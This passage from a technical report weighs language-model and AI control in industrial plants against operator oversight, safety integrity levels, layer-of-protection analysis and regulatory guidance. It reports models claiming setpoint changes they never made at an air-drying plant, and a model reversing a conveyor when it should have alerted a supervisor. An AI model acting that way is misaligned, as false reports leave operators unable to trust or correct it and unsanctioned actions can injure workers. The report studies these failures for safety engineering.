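An operator who followed only the model's messages would have believed the plant was under active control. Joo and Kim conclude that the log of the deterministic layer should be the official record, and this run strongly supports that. In two runs, they put the current readings in every prompt and asked again when the model answered without using a tool. Unsupported claims fell from 47–59% to 31–38%, but those two runs were also shorter.

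### Conveyor commands in Stuttgart

Xia and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart work with a laboratory production line that has modules for transport, production, testing and storage. The model has to choose the right next step for a workpiece rather than hold a temperature steady. Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), brings together the experiments on this line and the work that followed.

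A sensor signal leads to a movement in five steps:

1. A proximity sensor on conveyor C1 detects a carrier, and its signal changes.
2. Following a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, software adds "BG56 detects a carrier at the infeed of conveyor C1" to an event log.
3. The agent for that station receives the new line. Its prompt also describes the station's sensors and actuators, its standard procedure and the functions that the agent may call.
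4. The model replies with `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs the conveyor forward for 13 seconds.
5. A command handler passes the call to the equipment, and the movement produces new events.

Other functions read a workpiece's radio tag or alert a supervisor. A manager agent divides the user's request into tasks for the stations. The model controls actuators more directly here than in the Korean plant, because it sets how long the conveyor runs. A conventional program could instead run the conveyor until the next sensor detects the carrier, so that a wrong duration from the model would do no harm.

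The hardware result comes from an earlier version, which planned a whole sequence of steps in advance. It used text-davinci-003, a very old OpenAI model. Of 50 different requests, 88% led to a plan that ran on the line and achieved its goal. With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 76% and 95%. People monitored the experiments continuously.

The event-driven version also runs on the line, but its published scores come from an offline test. The researchers operated the line by hand, recorded the events and noted the correct command at 100 points. They then checked whether each model would have given the same command. The scores were:

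| Model | All 100 cases | 68 routine cases | 32 unexpected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 100% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen2-72B | 70% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 53% | 3% |

GPT-4o responded correctly every time when the prompt contained a procedure to follow, but was wrong more than half the time when it didn't. This is a weakness because the main attraction of language models is their ability to handle unexpected situations. In one case, conveyor C1 failed to move forward, and the model ran it backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam when it should have alerted the supervisor. Reversing the conveyor might have worked, but it might also have injured someone who was reaching in to clear the jam.

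After further training, several models scored between 95% and 100%, and Xia's thesis lists this among its main results. But the researchers trained the models on the same 100 cases they used for the test, including the "unexpected" ones. The high scores therefore show that a model can memorise the correct commands for one machine, but not that it can handle a new situation.

Two later studies in the thesis didn't use the production line. In one, language models adjusted the order of ingredients and the mixing intensity in a simulated container until the mixture was uniform. Xia evaluated this only qualitatively. In the other, models turned the datasheets of 20 industrial components into standard digital descriptions, and between 62% and 79% of the entries were usable without correction. The agents need such descriptions because they can act only on equipment that has been described to them.

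Xia considers conventional PLC control still more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks, and says the agents should work as assistants under human supervision.

### An experiment on a particle accelerator

Mistakes have far more serious consequences at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that supplies intense light to more than 40 beamlines, where scientists run experiments. They lose at least 30 minutes whenever the beam is interrupted. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues connected a language-model system to the accelerator's controls in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025).

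In the demonstration, a user asked in plain English for a measurement. The system had to look up the widest and narrowest gaps that each adjustable magnet in a group had used in the past three days. It then had to move each magnet through that range and back in 30 steps, measuring the height of the beam at each step.

The system first wrote a complete plan that a person could inspect. An agent matched phrases such as "beam size" to the right control variables in a database of about 10,000. The model then wrote a Python script, and software checked the code. Because the script would move equipment, an operator had to approve it before it ran. The measurement took about an hour and showed that the beam's height didn't depend on whether the gap was opening or closing.

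This experiment ran on a production machine, but the language model only wrote the script beforehand. Ordinary code then moved the magnets, so the model wasn't in the control loop. Hellert and colleagues describe the execution as autonomous, which overstates the system's independence because it needs approval for every write to the controls.

They also report that preparation became faster by two orders of magnitude, from several hours to a few minutes. The saving is large, but going from four hours to four minutes would be a factor of 60, not 100, and the manual time is an estimate of what such work usually takes. The demonstration covers only one request, so it doesn't show how often the system writes a wrong script.

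### Setpoints for a working office

Air conditioning is a lower-risk setting for testing a language model as a supervisor. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose setpoints in a working office, using sensor readings, heat maps of the room and occupants' comments.

According to the summary in *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on a similar controller, the office used 47.9% less energy than under the baseline, and dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%. The heat maps made no significant difference.

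A saving of almost half depends as much on the baseline as on the model. If the office had previously cooled empty areas, a simple timer could have saved some of that energy. Differences in weather can also distort the comparison with the baseline. The trial is still valuable because it took place in a real office, where people could tell the model how comfortable they were.

### How much evidence comes from real plants?

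The table lists the trials on full-size equipment and on the Stuttgart line. Vyas and Mercangöz's heater kits and the miniature greenhouse were real hardware too, but much smaller and simpler.

| Equipment | Layer | What the model could do | Duration | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-drying plant, Joo and Kim | Supervisory, with a gate | Change one setpoint per run | 14 runs, at least one over 3 hours | None | Target band reached in 12 of 14 |
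| Laboratory production line, Xia | Sequence control | Plan and call equipment functions | 50 requests | None | 88% carried out successfully |
| Particle accelerator, Hellert and colleagues | Script written beforehand | Write code that moves magnets, with operator approval | One measurement of about an hour | Estimated time for manual work | Measurement completed, preparation in minutes |
| Office air conditioning, Sawada and colleagues | Supervisory | Choose setpoints | – | Baseline operation | 47.9% less energy |

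None of these trials compared the language model with a well-tuned model predictive controller, and none involved a process where a wrong setpoint could cause a fire or a toxic release. Only the accelerator and the office were serving their usual users during the trials.

Surveys of the field describe the same shortage. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged no study ready for industry now, three ready in the near term and 63 suitable only for research. They think language models are more immediately useful for sorting out inconsistent sensor names and helping operators find information.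 *ThermoLLM* calls language-model control of HVAC "already highly feasible", which is true only in the sense that a model can choose the setpoints in one real office.

Du and Chan, who cover control systems more broadly, say that text-only models rarely move physical hardware on their own. They consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem.

In wastewater treatment, language models have so far mostly retrieved, summarised and explained existing knowledge, according to *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026). The field might be a good place for further trials, because its biological processes are slow enough for a model that needs a minute to answer.

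## What do operating plants use today, and does human approval make it safe?

Suppliers of control systems already sell "AI agents" to refineries, gas plants and power stations, but the term covers two different kinds of software. Products built on language models mostly monitor the plant, explain what is happening and recommend actions to an operator. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning act on the plant directly.

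### Which language-model products can write to the controls?

Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant, an addition to its distributed control system, in March. Its language models analyse live data and knowledge collected at the site, and warn operators of problems before an alarm goes off. Honeywell says the warnings in pilots came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. One pilot was at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, on a unit that heats heavy oil residue until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. DQIndia's *Honeywell and TotalEnergies pilot AI-assisted control room* reports that the software forecast five events there, on average 12 minutes ahead. These are all company figures, and they leave out false warnings and alarms that the software failed to predict.

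According to Honeywell's brochure *Experion Operations Assistant*, an expert or senior operator must approve an analysis and its recommended action before operators can see them. Honeywell doesn't mention any write access for the product.

In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, to launch in the autumn, with 28 more planned. The five explain stalled start-ups, summarise alarms, predict equipment failures, look for root causes and find badly tuned control loops. Emerson describes them as "taking action with human approval", which could mean that either the software or the operator makes the change after approval. For the agent that finds badly tuned loops, Emerson's *Ovation Loop Performance Monitor Agent* (2026) specifies "Advisory-only by design, with no writes to the controller", so the software does not make the change.

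The three agents that Schneider Electric (2026) announced in October with the chip maker NVIDIA and the computer company HPE may go further. One monitors control systems and "recommends or initiates corrective actions". Another deals with cyberattacks, and a third can make changes that save energy. Schneider Electric doesn't specify which equipment the agents may change, or which changes need approval. An energy-saving change could be a new reactor setpoint or just a dimmed light. The release names the Chilean paper producer CMPC as a practical example, but CMPC has used the underlying monitoring system for three years, and the agents are a future step there.

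Honeywell also introduced a more autonomous product, Experion Cognition, in June and plans to begin sales in the third quarter (Honeywell, 2026). The company says the product makes "automated decisions", and its chief of process automation claims it brings autonomous control rooms into production. However, the demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi was a proof of concept.

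Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that the product uses a small language model to turn the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, which experts verify before operators can use them. The language model generates nothing while the plant is responding to a fault. Its role is therefore close to writing a controller in advance, which engineers can test without time pressure.

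Experion Cognition can also replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, without waiting for an operator. This might have saved the timber in the RISE kiln test, but it can cause harm if the software replaces the wrong sensor's reading. Suppose the feed sensor on the heated tank starts to read 35 °C when the feed is at 30 °C. If the software wrongly identifies the tank's sensor as the faulty one and calculates the tank temperature from the heater power and the feed reading, it gets 35 + 50 = 85 °C. The PID loop then cuts the heater to 45%, and the tank cools to 75 °C while the display shows 80 °C.

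| Product | Can it act on the plant, according to the company? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell Experion Operations Assistant | No write access mentioned | On sale since March 2026 |
| Emerson loop monitor | No | Launch planned for autumn 2026 |
| Emerson's other four agents | Only with human approval | Launch planned for autumn 2026 |
| Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE agents | Yes, within limits the company doesn't specify | Announced October 2026 |
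| Honeywell Experion Cognition | Yes, some automatic actions | Proof of concept in June 2026 |

TechTarget similarly reports in a trade analysis that industrial agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, and that their use in production is still limited.

Some claims of autonomy are too vague to classify. IoT M2M Council's *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI* reports that a system from the two companies completed more than 6,000 hours of autonomous operation at a hydrogen producer. The system's AI agents test automation logic in simulation before anyone installs it. If ordinary control code then ran the plant, those hours are evidence about that code rather than about a language model in control.

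### A gas plant under reinforcement learning

Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia processes natural gas, which often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes these out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam so it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves acid gas in the product, and too much wastes energy.

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling this unit "directly and autonomously". For an agent that learned to control the heated tank, the reward each minute might be

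R = −|T − 80| − w · u

where T is the temperature in °C, u is the heater power in percent and w is the price put on energy. One point less power eventually cools the tank by 1 °C, so it costs 1 in accuracy and gains w in energy. If w is 0.5, the best policy holds 80 °C. If w is 1.2, the best policy is to switch the heater off, which is one reason to try such an agent in simulation first.

Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The agents work through the plant's existing Yokogawa control system so that its safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the interlocks stayed intact.

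Yokogawa reports preliminary results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions. The company doesn't describe the earlier control system in enough detail to tell how much of the savings better-tuned conventional controllers could have achieved.

Engineer Live also says the learning algorithm works without a predefined model, which is true only in the narrow sense that the agents may not contain equations for the plant. They learned from a simulator, so any error in it could have led them to learn the wrong behavior.

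### Google's cooling system

Google moved from advice to direct control of data-centre cooling several years earlier. Its first system recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them. This cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2018, Google let the software make the changes itself in several data centres, under the supervision of operators (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

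ITWeb quotes the company's description of each cycle. Every five minutes, the software takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then verifies the actions. This is close to model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model of the plant, whose actions must pass a deterministic check.

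MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* repeats Google's figures for the autonomous version, a 12% improvement at first and around 30% after nine months. The starting points may differ, so the advisory version's 40% and the autonomous version's 30% don't show that advice works better than direct control.

A separate Google experiment did use reinforcement learning. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) report in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* that an agent learned within a few hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor safely.

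Fadhili and the data centres are good precedents for bounded autonomy. In both, the companies let a controller whose reasoning is hard to inspect run real equipment, but they limited what it could change and kept conventional control underneath it. An engineer could build the same boundaries around a language model.

But the results are weak evidence of how a language model would behave inside those boundaries. A controller like Fadhili's typically receives the same set of measurements at every step and returns numbers for the same few variables, usually within a fraction of a second. Its developers can train it on thousands of simulated hours of the plant it will run. A general language model learned mostly from text about other things, and a small ambiguity in its prompt can change its goal, as happened on Rosenthal's distillation column. Unlike a controller that outputs only numbers, it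 can also report setpoint changes it never made, as the models did at the Korean air-drying plant.

### How good does the operator's check have to be?

With most of the language-model products, safety rests on the operator who approves or rejects the advice. In Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor*, the data sheet for an assistant that the company's new agents require, Emerson warns that generated content may be inaccurate or incomplete and makes users responsible for reviewing it. If a share p of the recommendations is harmful and the operator catches a share d of those, then

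share of harmful recommendations carried out = p · (1 − d)

A better model can leave a plant worse off if the operator starts checking its recommendations less carefully, which is a well-known effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 recommendation in 200 is harmful and a careful operator catches 90% of the harmful ones, so 5 in every 10,000 recommendations do harm. The supplier then improves the model so that only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, but after months of good advice the operator catches only 30% of those. Now 7 in every 10,000 do harm.

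Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance on automation "misuse". In experiments they describe, people who monitored a reliable automatic system while doing other tasks, as control-room operators nearly always do, missed many of its failures. People did much better when monitoring was their only task.

The opposite error, which Parasuraman and Riley call "disuse", is to ignore a system that has given too many false alarms. Even accurate software can cause this if the event it predicts is rare. Suppose an upset occurs in 10 of every 1,000 ten-minute periods, and the software predicts 95% of upsets but also gives a false warning in 5% of quiet periods. It gives 9.5 correct warnings and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% of its warnings are correct, and an operator may reasonably stop reading them. The lack of false-warning figures for the Honeywell pilots is therefore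 an important gap.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators may be unable to check the advice even when they try. An operator who used to adjust the process by hand knew how it responded, and needed that knowledge to notice that a proposed change was wrong. This skill fades without practice, and operators get less practice if the software makes all the routine decisions, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens. Watching the process is a poor substitute for controlling it, because even motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to research Bainbridge cites.

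Suppliers advertise their products as a way to make up for operators' lack of experience. Emerson's *Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* (2026) lists "Reduce reliance on expert operators" among the benefits. Honeywell says that Experion Cognition helps less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* presents Honeywell's assistant as an alternative to six months or a year of training by an experienced colleague. Good advice may well help new operators perform better, but if a plant relies on their approval for safety, the people who must catch bad advice are those least able to recognise it. The Brigham Young University heater study had the same weakness, because the people who were asked to approve the settings of an MPC couldn't tune one themselves.

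Time pressure makes the check even harder. Bainbridge points out that if a computer makes a decision because it can consider more information, faster, than a person can, the person can't redo the decision in time to verify it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. In the earlier example, a heater stuck at 70% power takes the tank from 80 °C to its 95 °C trip point in 166 seconds. An operator who spends two minutes checking a recommendation finds the tank at 92.6 °C, with 46 seconds left for the action to work. Honeywell's 5 to 10 minutes of warning is longer, but it also has to cover the time the plant takes to respond.

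The companies' releases and product sheets describe no test in which operators received deliberately wrong advice, so it is unknown how many bad recommendations operators would catch with these products. A plant could run such a test on its training simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with good ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators approve. The test should last for months, because over-reliance takes time to develop and operators would be at their most alert in a half-day session.

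### What makes approval meaningful

Official guidance asks for human oversight of AI in plants, but approval does little unless the operator has evidence that doesn't come from the model. If the model recommends less feed because a reactor is overheating, the screen should also show the reading from a second temperature sensor and the position of the cooling valve. The model's explanation can't serve as this evidence, because it is based on the same readings as the recommendation and may be equally wrong. In the kiln test, an operator who saw only the false humidity reading would probably have approved continuing.

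A recommendation should also expire. Suppose the model proposes more heat when the tank is at 80 °C, and the operator approves it four minutes later, when the tank has reached 84 °C. The proposal may have been right at 80 °C but is now harmful. The deterministic layer should therefore repeat its checks with fresh measurements when the operator approves the proposal.

The software should never treat an unanswered request as approval. In normal operation, it can keep the last setpoint. But if a heater is stuck on, doing nothing lets the tank overheat, so the default has to be a fixed protective action, such as cutting the heater's power. Engineers have to choose a default for each kind of fault before the plant starts.

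When a decision can't wait for a proper check, it is better to approve the response earlier. Experion Cognition lets the plant's own experts spend days reviewing an instruction with the plant drawings in front of them. But they can only approve responses to situations that somebody has foreseen.

### Operators make mistakes too

The usual reply is that operators already make mistakes without a language model. Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* reports that a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once, making the original cause very hard to find. According to Control Global, Honeywell offering manager Colin Hams said at the company's 2026 user conference that operators can actively monitor only three to five items during a start-up or an abnormal event. He also said that human factors contribute to 40% of abnormal situations and unplanned shutdowns. These figures come from companies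 that sell a remedy, but the problem is real.

It would therefore be unfair to compare the model with a perfect operator. Suppose that during an alarm flood an operator alone chooses the wrong action in 20% of cases, and the model is wrong in 10%. If the operator approved everything the model proposed, the error rate would fall from 20% to 10%. That would be a good reason to use the model, but the operator's approval would add nothing to safety.

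The model's error rate may also be much higher during an alarm flood than on an ordinary day. On the Stuttgart production line, GPT-4o did far worse in unexpected cases than in routine ones. A fair test would use the same simulated floods to compare operators working alone, with a language model, and with conventional software that groups related alarms by fixed rules.

Emerson's alarm agent has a fairly cautious design. It adds a summary of the likely cause but leaves the existing alarm display unchanged, so an operator can still find an alarm that the summary misses. During an alarm flood, however, the full list is too long to read, so the operator reads the summary and may not look any further. The agent also identifies nuisance alarms and proposes ways to deal with them. This function is probably safer because engineers can review the proposals when the plant is running normally.

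## How much proof of reliability do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Gates and operators catch some of a language model's dangerous setpoints. To judge whether they catch enough, an engineer has to know how often the model produces one. Testing can put an upper limit on that rate, but establishing a low limit takes a very large number of tests.

### Three million clean decisions

A model that chooses a setpoint every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose each decision has the same chance p of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance of N safe decisions in a row is then (1 − p)^N. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. This leaves approximately

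p ≤ 3/N

where the 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05.

After 600 test decisions without a dangerous one, the probability that any given decision is dangerous could still be 0.5%, or about 526 dangerous setpoints a year. Showing that the rate is below one dangerous setpoint in ten years takes about 3.2 million decisions if none is dangerous, and about 5 million if one is.

One plant would need 30 years to make 3.2 million decisions. In general, Y years of live operation without a dangerous decision support a claim of at most 3/Y dangerous decisions a year, however often the model decides. If a model takes ten seconds per decision, 100 copies running in a simulator could make 3.2 million decisions in four days, but the result would apply to the real plant only as far as the simulator matches it. For comparison, the live trial at the Korean air-drying plant produced 61 commands.

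The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 600 decisions come from 50 one-hour runs, and misreading the task tends to spoil a whole run, as it did on Rosenthal's distillation column. The test then contains only 50 independent trials, and up to 6% of hours could go wrong. The total is again about 526 a year, but these are now hours, each of which can contain twelve dangerous decisions.

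Conditions on the plant may also differ from those in the test. On a live plant, 600 decisions cover 50 hours, perhaps with only one delivery of feed and one spell of weather. Suppose an unusual condition affects one decision in 1,000, and the model gets half of those decisions wrong. The model would make about 53 dangerous decisions a year, yet it would have a 74% chance of making no errors in 600 randomly chosen decisions. If the test left out the unusual condition, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

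### What a safety integrity level means

Engineers who design shutdown systems also have to show that failures are very rare. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe how to do this. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both grade each safety function, such as switching off the tank's heater at 95 °C, by its safety integrity level (SIL).

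| Level | Chance of failure when the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that works continuously | Failure-free years needed to show this by operation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 |

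The last column applies the 3/N rule to the highest hourly rate allowed at each level. Nobody can run such a test, so for hardware, engineers start from the known failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails dangerously λ times a year and technicians test it every D years, a failure goes unnoticed for D/2 years on average, so the sensor is out of order for a fraction λ · D/2 of the time. With one failure in 100 years and a yearly test, that is 0.5%.

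This method suits parts that break at random. A language model's errors are mostly systematic, meaning they come from its design, training or instructions and tend to recur under the same conditions. According to the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC (2003)), many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively. The standards therefore also regulate how people specify, write, review and test conventional software. Engineers can't review a model's billions of parameters line by line, as they can the code of a shutdown function.

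SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. A model that decides every five minutes would need to make 3.6 million decisions without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this limit. Even then it wouldn't qualify for SIL 1, because the test provides no evidence about how the model was developed.

### Limited credit for ordinary control systems

A plant's ordinary control system, usually a DCS, doesn't have to meet these standards, so the standards limit how much a safety analysis may rely on it. The 2003 IEC edition required the risk reduction claimed for such a system to be less than a factor of 10. The current edition allows a factor of exactly 10, according to a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis, whose president, Ed Marszal, has worked on the committee for the related American standard since 1994.

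A gate that runs in the DCS falls under this limit, however well its code performs in tests. Schall's checks caught every faulty proposal of the kinds they covered, but if they ran in an ordinary control system, a safety analysis could assume only that they stop nine out of ten.

The limit makes sense because a control system can fail in ways that a test of its code doesn't cover. Marszal points out that plants generally change ordinary control loops without a formal review, and that someone may leave a loop in manual mode. A backup controller doesn't solve the problem, because it takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed.

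IEC 61511 also limits how reliable engineers may assume a control system to be when its failure starts an accident. According to Kenexis, they must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and most companies round this to one every ten years. Marszal considers this pessimistic for an ordinary control loop, because at that rate a plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year.

Assuming one failure in ten years could be far too optimistic for a language model. In Schall's experiment, at least 10% of the runs in every scenario produced an unsafe proposal. The standard sets only a minimum failure rate, so it doesn't prevent an engineer from using one in ten years for a language model. The engineer has to choose a higher rate where the evidence calls for it.

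The standard also allows no more than two parts of an accident scenario to depend on the same control system. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow controller fails and too little liquid passes through, the tubes can overheat and burst. To prevent this, the control system might sound an alarm for the operator and turn the flame down to a minimum. The failed controller, the alarm and the automatic response all depend on one control system. Since the failed controller is already one of the two permitted parts, the analysis may count the alarm or the automatic response, but not both.

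### A bad setpoint against three layers

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident gets past all the safeguards. It multiplies the frequency of the initial error by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, fails:

f = f₀ · P₁ · P₂ · P₃

Suppose that overheating the tank could injure someone, and that the company tolerates this no more than once in 10,000 years. A gate checks the model's setpoint, an operator responds to a high-temperature alarm, and a safety instrumented system switches off the heater at 95 °C. With invented but reasonable numbers, the analysis looks like this:

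| Event | Assumed frequency or chance | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Model proposes a dangerous setpoint | Once a year | Once a year |
| Gate fails to block it | 1 in 10 | Once in 10 years |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| Safety instrumented system fails to act | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |

The design just meets the target, assuming the model produces no more than one dangerous setpoint a year. Confirming that rate by testing takes about 315,000 decisions without a dangerous setpoint. Without the three layers, the model itself would have to meet the target, and showing that it does would take 3.2 billion such decisions. Building and testing good layers is far easier than proving that a language model is safe without them.

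If the engineer had only the 600 clean decisions from earlier, the initial frequency could be as high as 526 a year. The same multiplication then gives an accident about once in 19 years. Even that estimate is unreliable, because the safety instrumented system would have to act about five times a year, and the chances of failure in the SIL table are for functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year.

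The standard doesn't mention language models, but an engineer should probably treat a setpoint written through the DCS as a control-system cause. If the gate and the alarm both run in that DCS, the analysis may count only one of them under the limit on control-system items, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. The company could move the gate or the alarm to separate equipment, or improve the safety instrumented system so that it fails only once in 1,000 demands.

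A layer also has to be independent of the error it is meant to stop. An operator who relies on the model's own explanation isn't independent, and neither is a second copy of the model that checks the first, because both copies may misread the same instruction in the same way.

### What happens when layers share a sensor?

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each layer that measures the tank's temperature has a sensor that is out of order 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and reads too low when it is. The chances in the table already include these sensor failures. The operator's 10% is 0.5% for the sensor plus 9.5% for everything else, and the safety instrumented system's 1% is 0.5% for the sensor plus 0.5% for everything else.

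If the alarm and the safety instrumented system use the same sensor, one fault disables both. The chance that both fail is then about

0.005 + 0.095 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

instead of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The accident becomes more than five times as likely, although neither layer has become less reliable on its own.

The gate can share the sensor too, if it uses the measured temperature to simulate each proposal. In the worst case, the PID loop also uses this sensor, so one sensor fault both overheats the tank and disables every layer. The accident then happens as often as the sensor fails, which is once in 100 years.

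| What uses the same sensor | Estimated frequency of the accident |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Once in 10,000 years |
| Alarm and safety instrumented system | Once in about 1,800 years |
| Gate, alarm and safety instrumented system | Once in about 200 years |
| All three layers and the PID loop | Once in about 100 years |

IEC therefore forbids a safety function from sharing a device with the control system if that device's failure would require the safety function to act, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

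Separate sensors can also fail together. Kenexis gives the example of two flow meters with separate connections to the same pipe, where dirty fluid can plug both at once. The standard requires engineers to look for such common causes of failure and to consider how independent, different and physically separate the layers are.

### Why a new model version needs new tests

A test result applies only to the system tested. For a language model, that system includes the model version, the prompt, the randomness setting, the tools, the plant documents it receives and the service that hosts it. Small changes to any of these can have large effects. Examples are the added instruction in Rosenthal's column and the renamed unit in Wang and colleagues' simulated room.

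Moving a model to another hosting service can also change its behaviour. The provider may store the model's parameters at lower precision to save money, apply different default settings or cut off long answers. Even a slower response matters in a control system.

Frequent updates also limit what live operation can prove. If the provider replaces the model every three months, each version runs for at most a quarter of a year. By the 3/Y formula, a quarter with no dangerous decisions still cannot rule out a rate of 12 a year. This is another reason to fix the model version and replay recorded faults before each update, as Vyas and colleagues recommend.

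Tests of the gate may also need repeating when the model changes, even if the gate's code has not. The share of bad setpoints that the gate catches depends on which mistakes the model makes. Suppose most of an old model's dangerous setpoints, such as 825 °C, come from misplaced decimal points, and the gate blocks nine out of ten. A better model may stop making this mistake but sometimes choose a plausible value that is wrong for the day's feed. The gate may catch hardly any of these errors, even though the new model makes fewer errors overall.

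CISA warns that changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. It uses the term "model drift" for the loss of accuracy that occurs when new data no longer resemble the training data. A new feedstock or a replaced pump may therefore be a reason to repeat the tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partner agencies give the most direct official advice on language models in plants. They warn against using these models for safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The warning appears under reliability in their guidance's list of risks.

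CISA uses "safety" to mean the prevention of physical harm to people or property. Choosing between 80 and 81 °C to save energy is therefore not a safety decision if both temperatures are harmless. But the guidance doesn't explain how to classify a setpoint that usually affects only cost but is dangerous at certain values. An engineer has to decide which values of each variable are a safety matter.

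The examples of suitable uses are mostly modest. At the PLC level, small pre-trained models can detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. In the DCS, predictive models can warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble. At the site-wide level, they can predict maintenance needs and support operators with recommendations. Language models and AI agents appear by name only at the business levels, where they can improve workflows.

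CISA also advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delay. It warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Plants can create points for human intervention by setting safety thresholds or comparing the AI's output with readings from other sensors. Operators should learn to check that output by other means, including their own senses.

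The advice on fail-safes is more concrete:

- The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Engineers should set thresholds for doing so, for example when the AI's performance falls too low.
- Safety and incident procedures should cover failures of the AI, including how to bypass or replace it.
- New systems should go through tests on non-production equipment, including real control hardware, before any test in production.

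A fallback threshold works only if the plant can detect poor performance. In the RISE kiln test, for example, the humidity reading was false, so a threshold based on it might never have triggered the fallback.

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model, so plants must use controls outside the model, on the network, to limit what it can change.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no failure rate or number of tests. Its one worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures. The example's targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but its safety requirement for false alarms is only that they be "rare". An engineer who wants a numerical safety target has to get it from the IEC standards and the company's own limits on risk.

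### New standards for AI in safety systems

The IEC standards grew out of experience with conventional equipment. For AI, there is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It describes risks and methods for three uses:

- AI that performs part of a safety function, such as deciding when to switch off the tank's heater
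- conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI
- AI that helps engineers design safety functions

The second use matches an arrangement in which a language model proposes setpoints and a conventional gate and safety instrumented system sit below it. This use is the easiest to justify with existing methods, because engineers can assess the conventional safety function without explaining the model. They still need to know how often the model will rely on that function.

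A technical report describes methods but doesn't set requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them in Part 1, with guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers the same three uses and includes details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when a round of voting on it closed in April 2026.

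### When is a model a safety component under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and one used in a plant can be high-risk if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition and the dates in July 2026.

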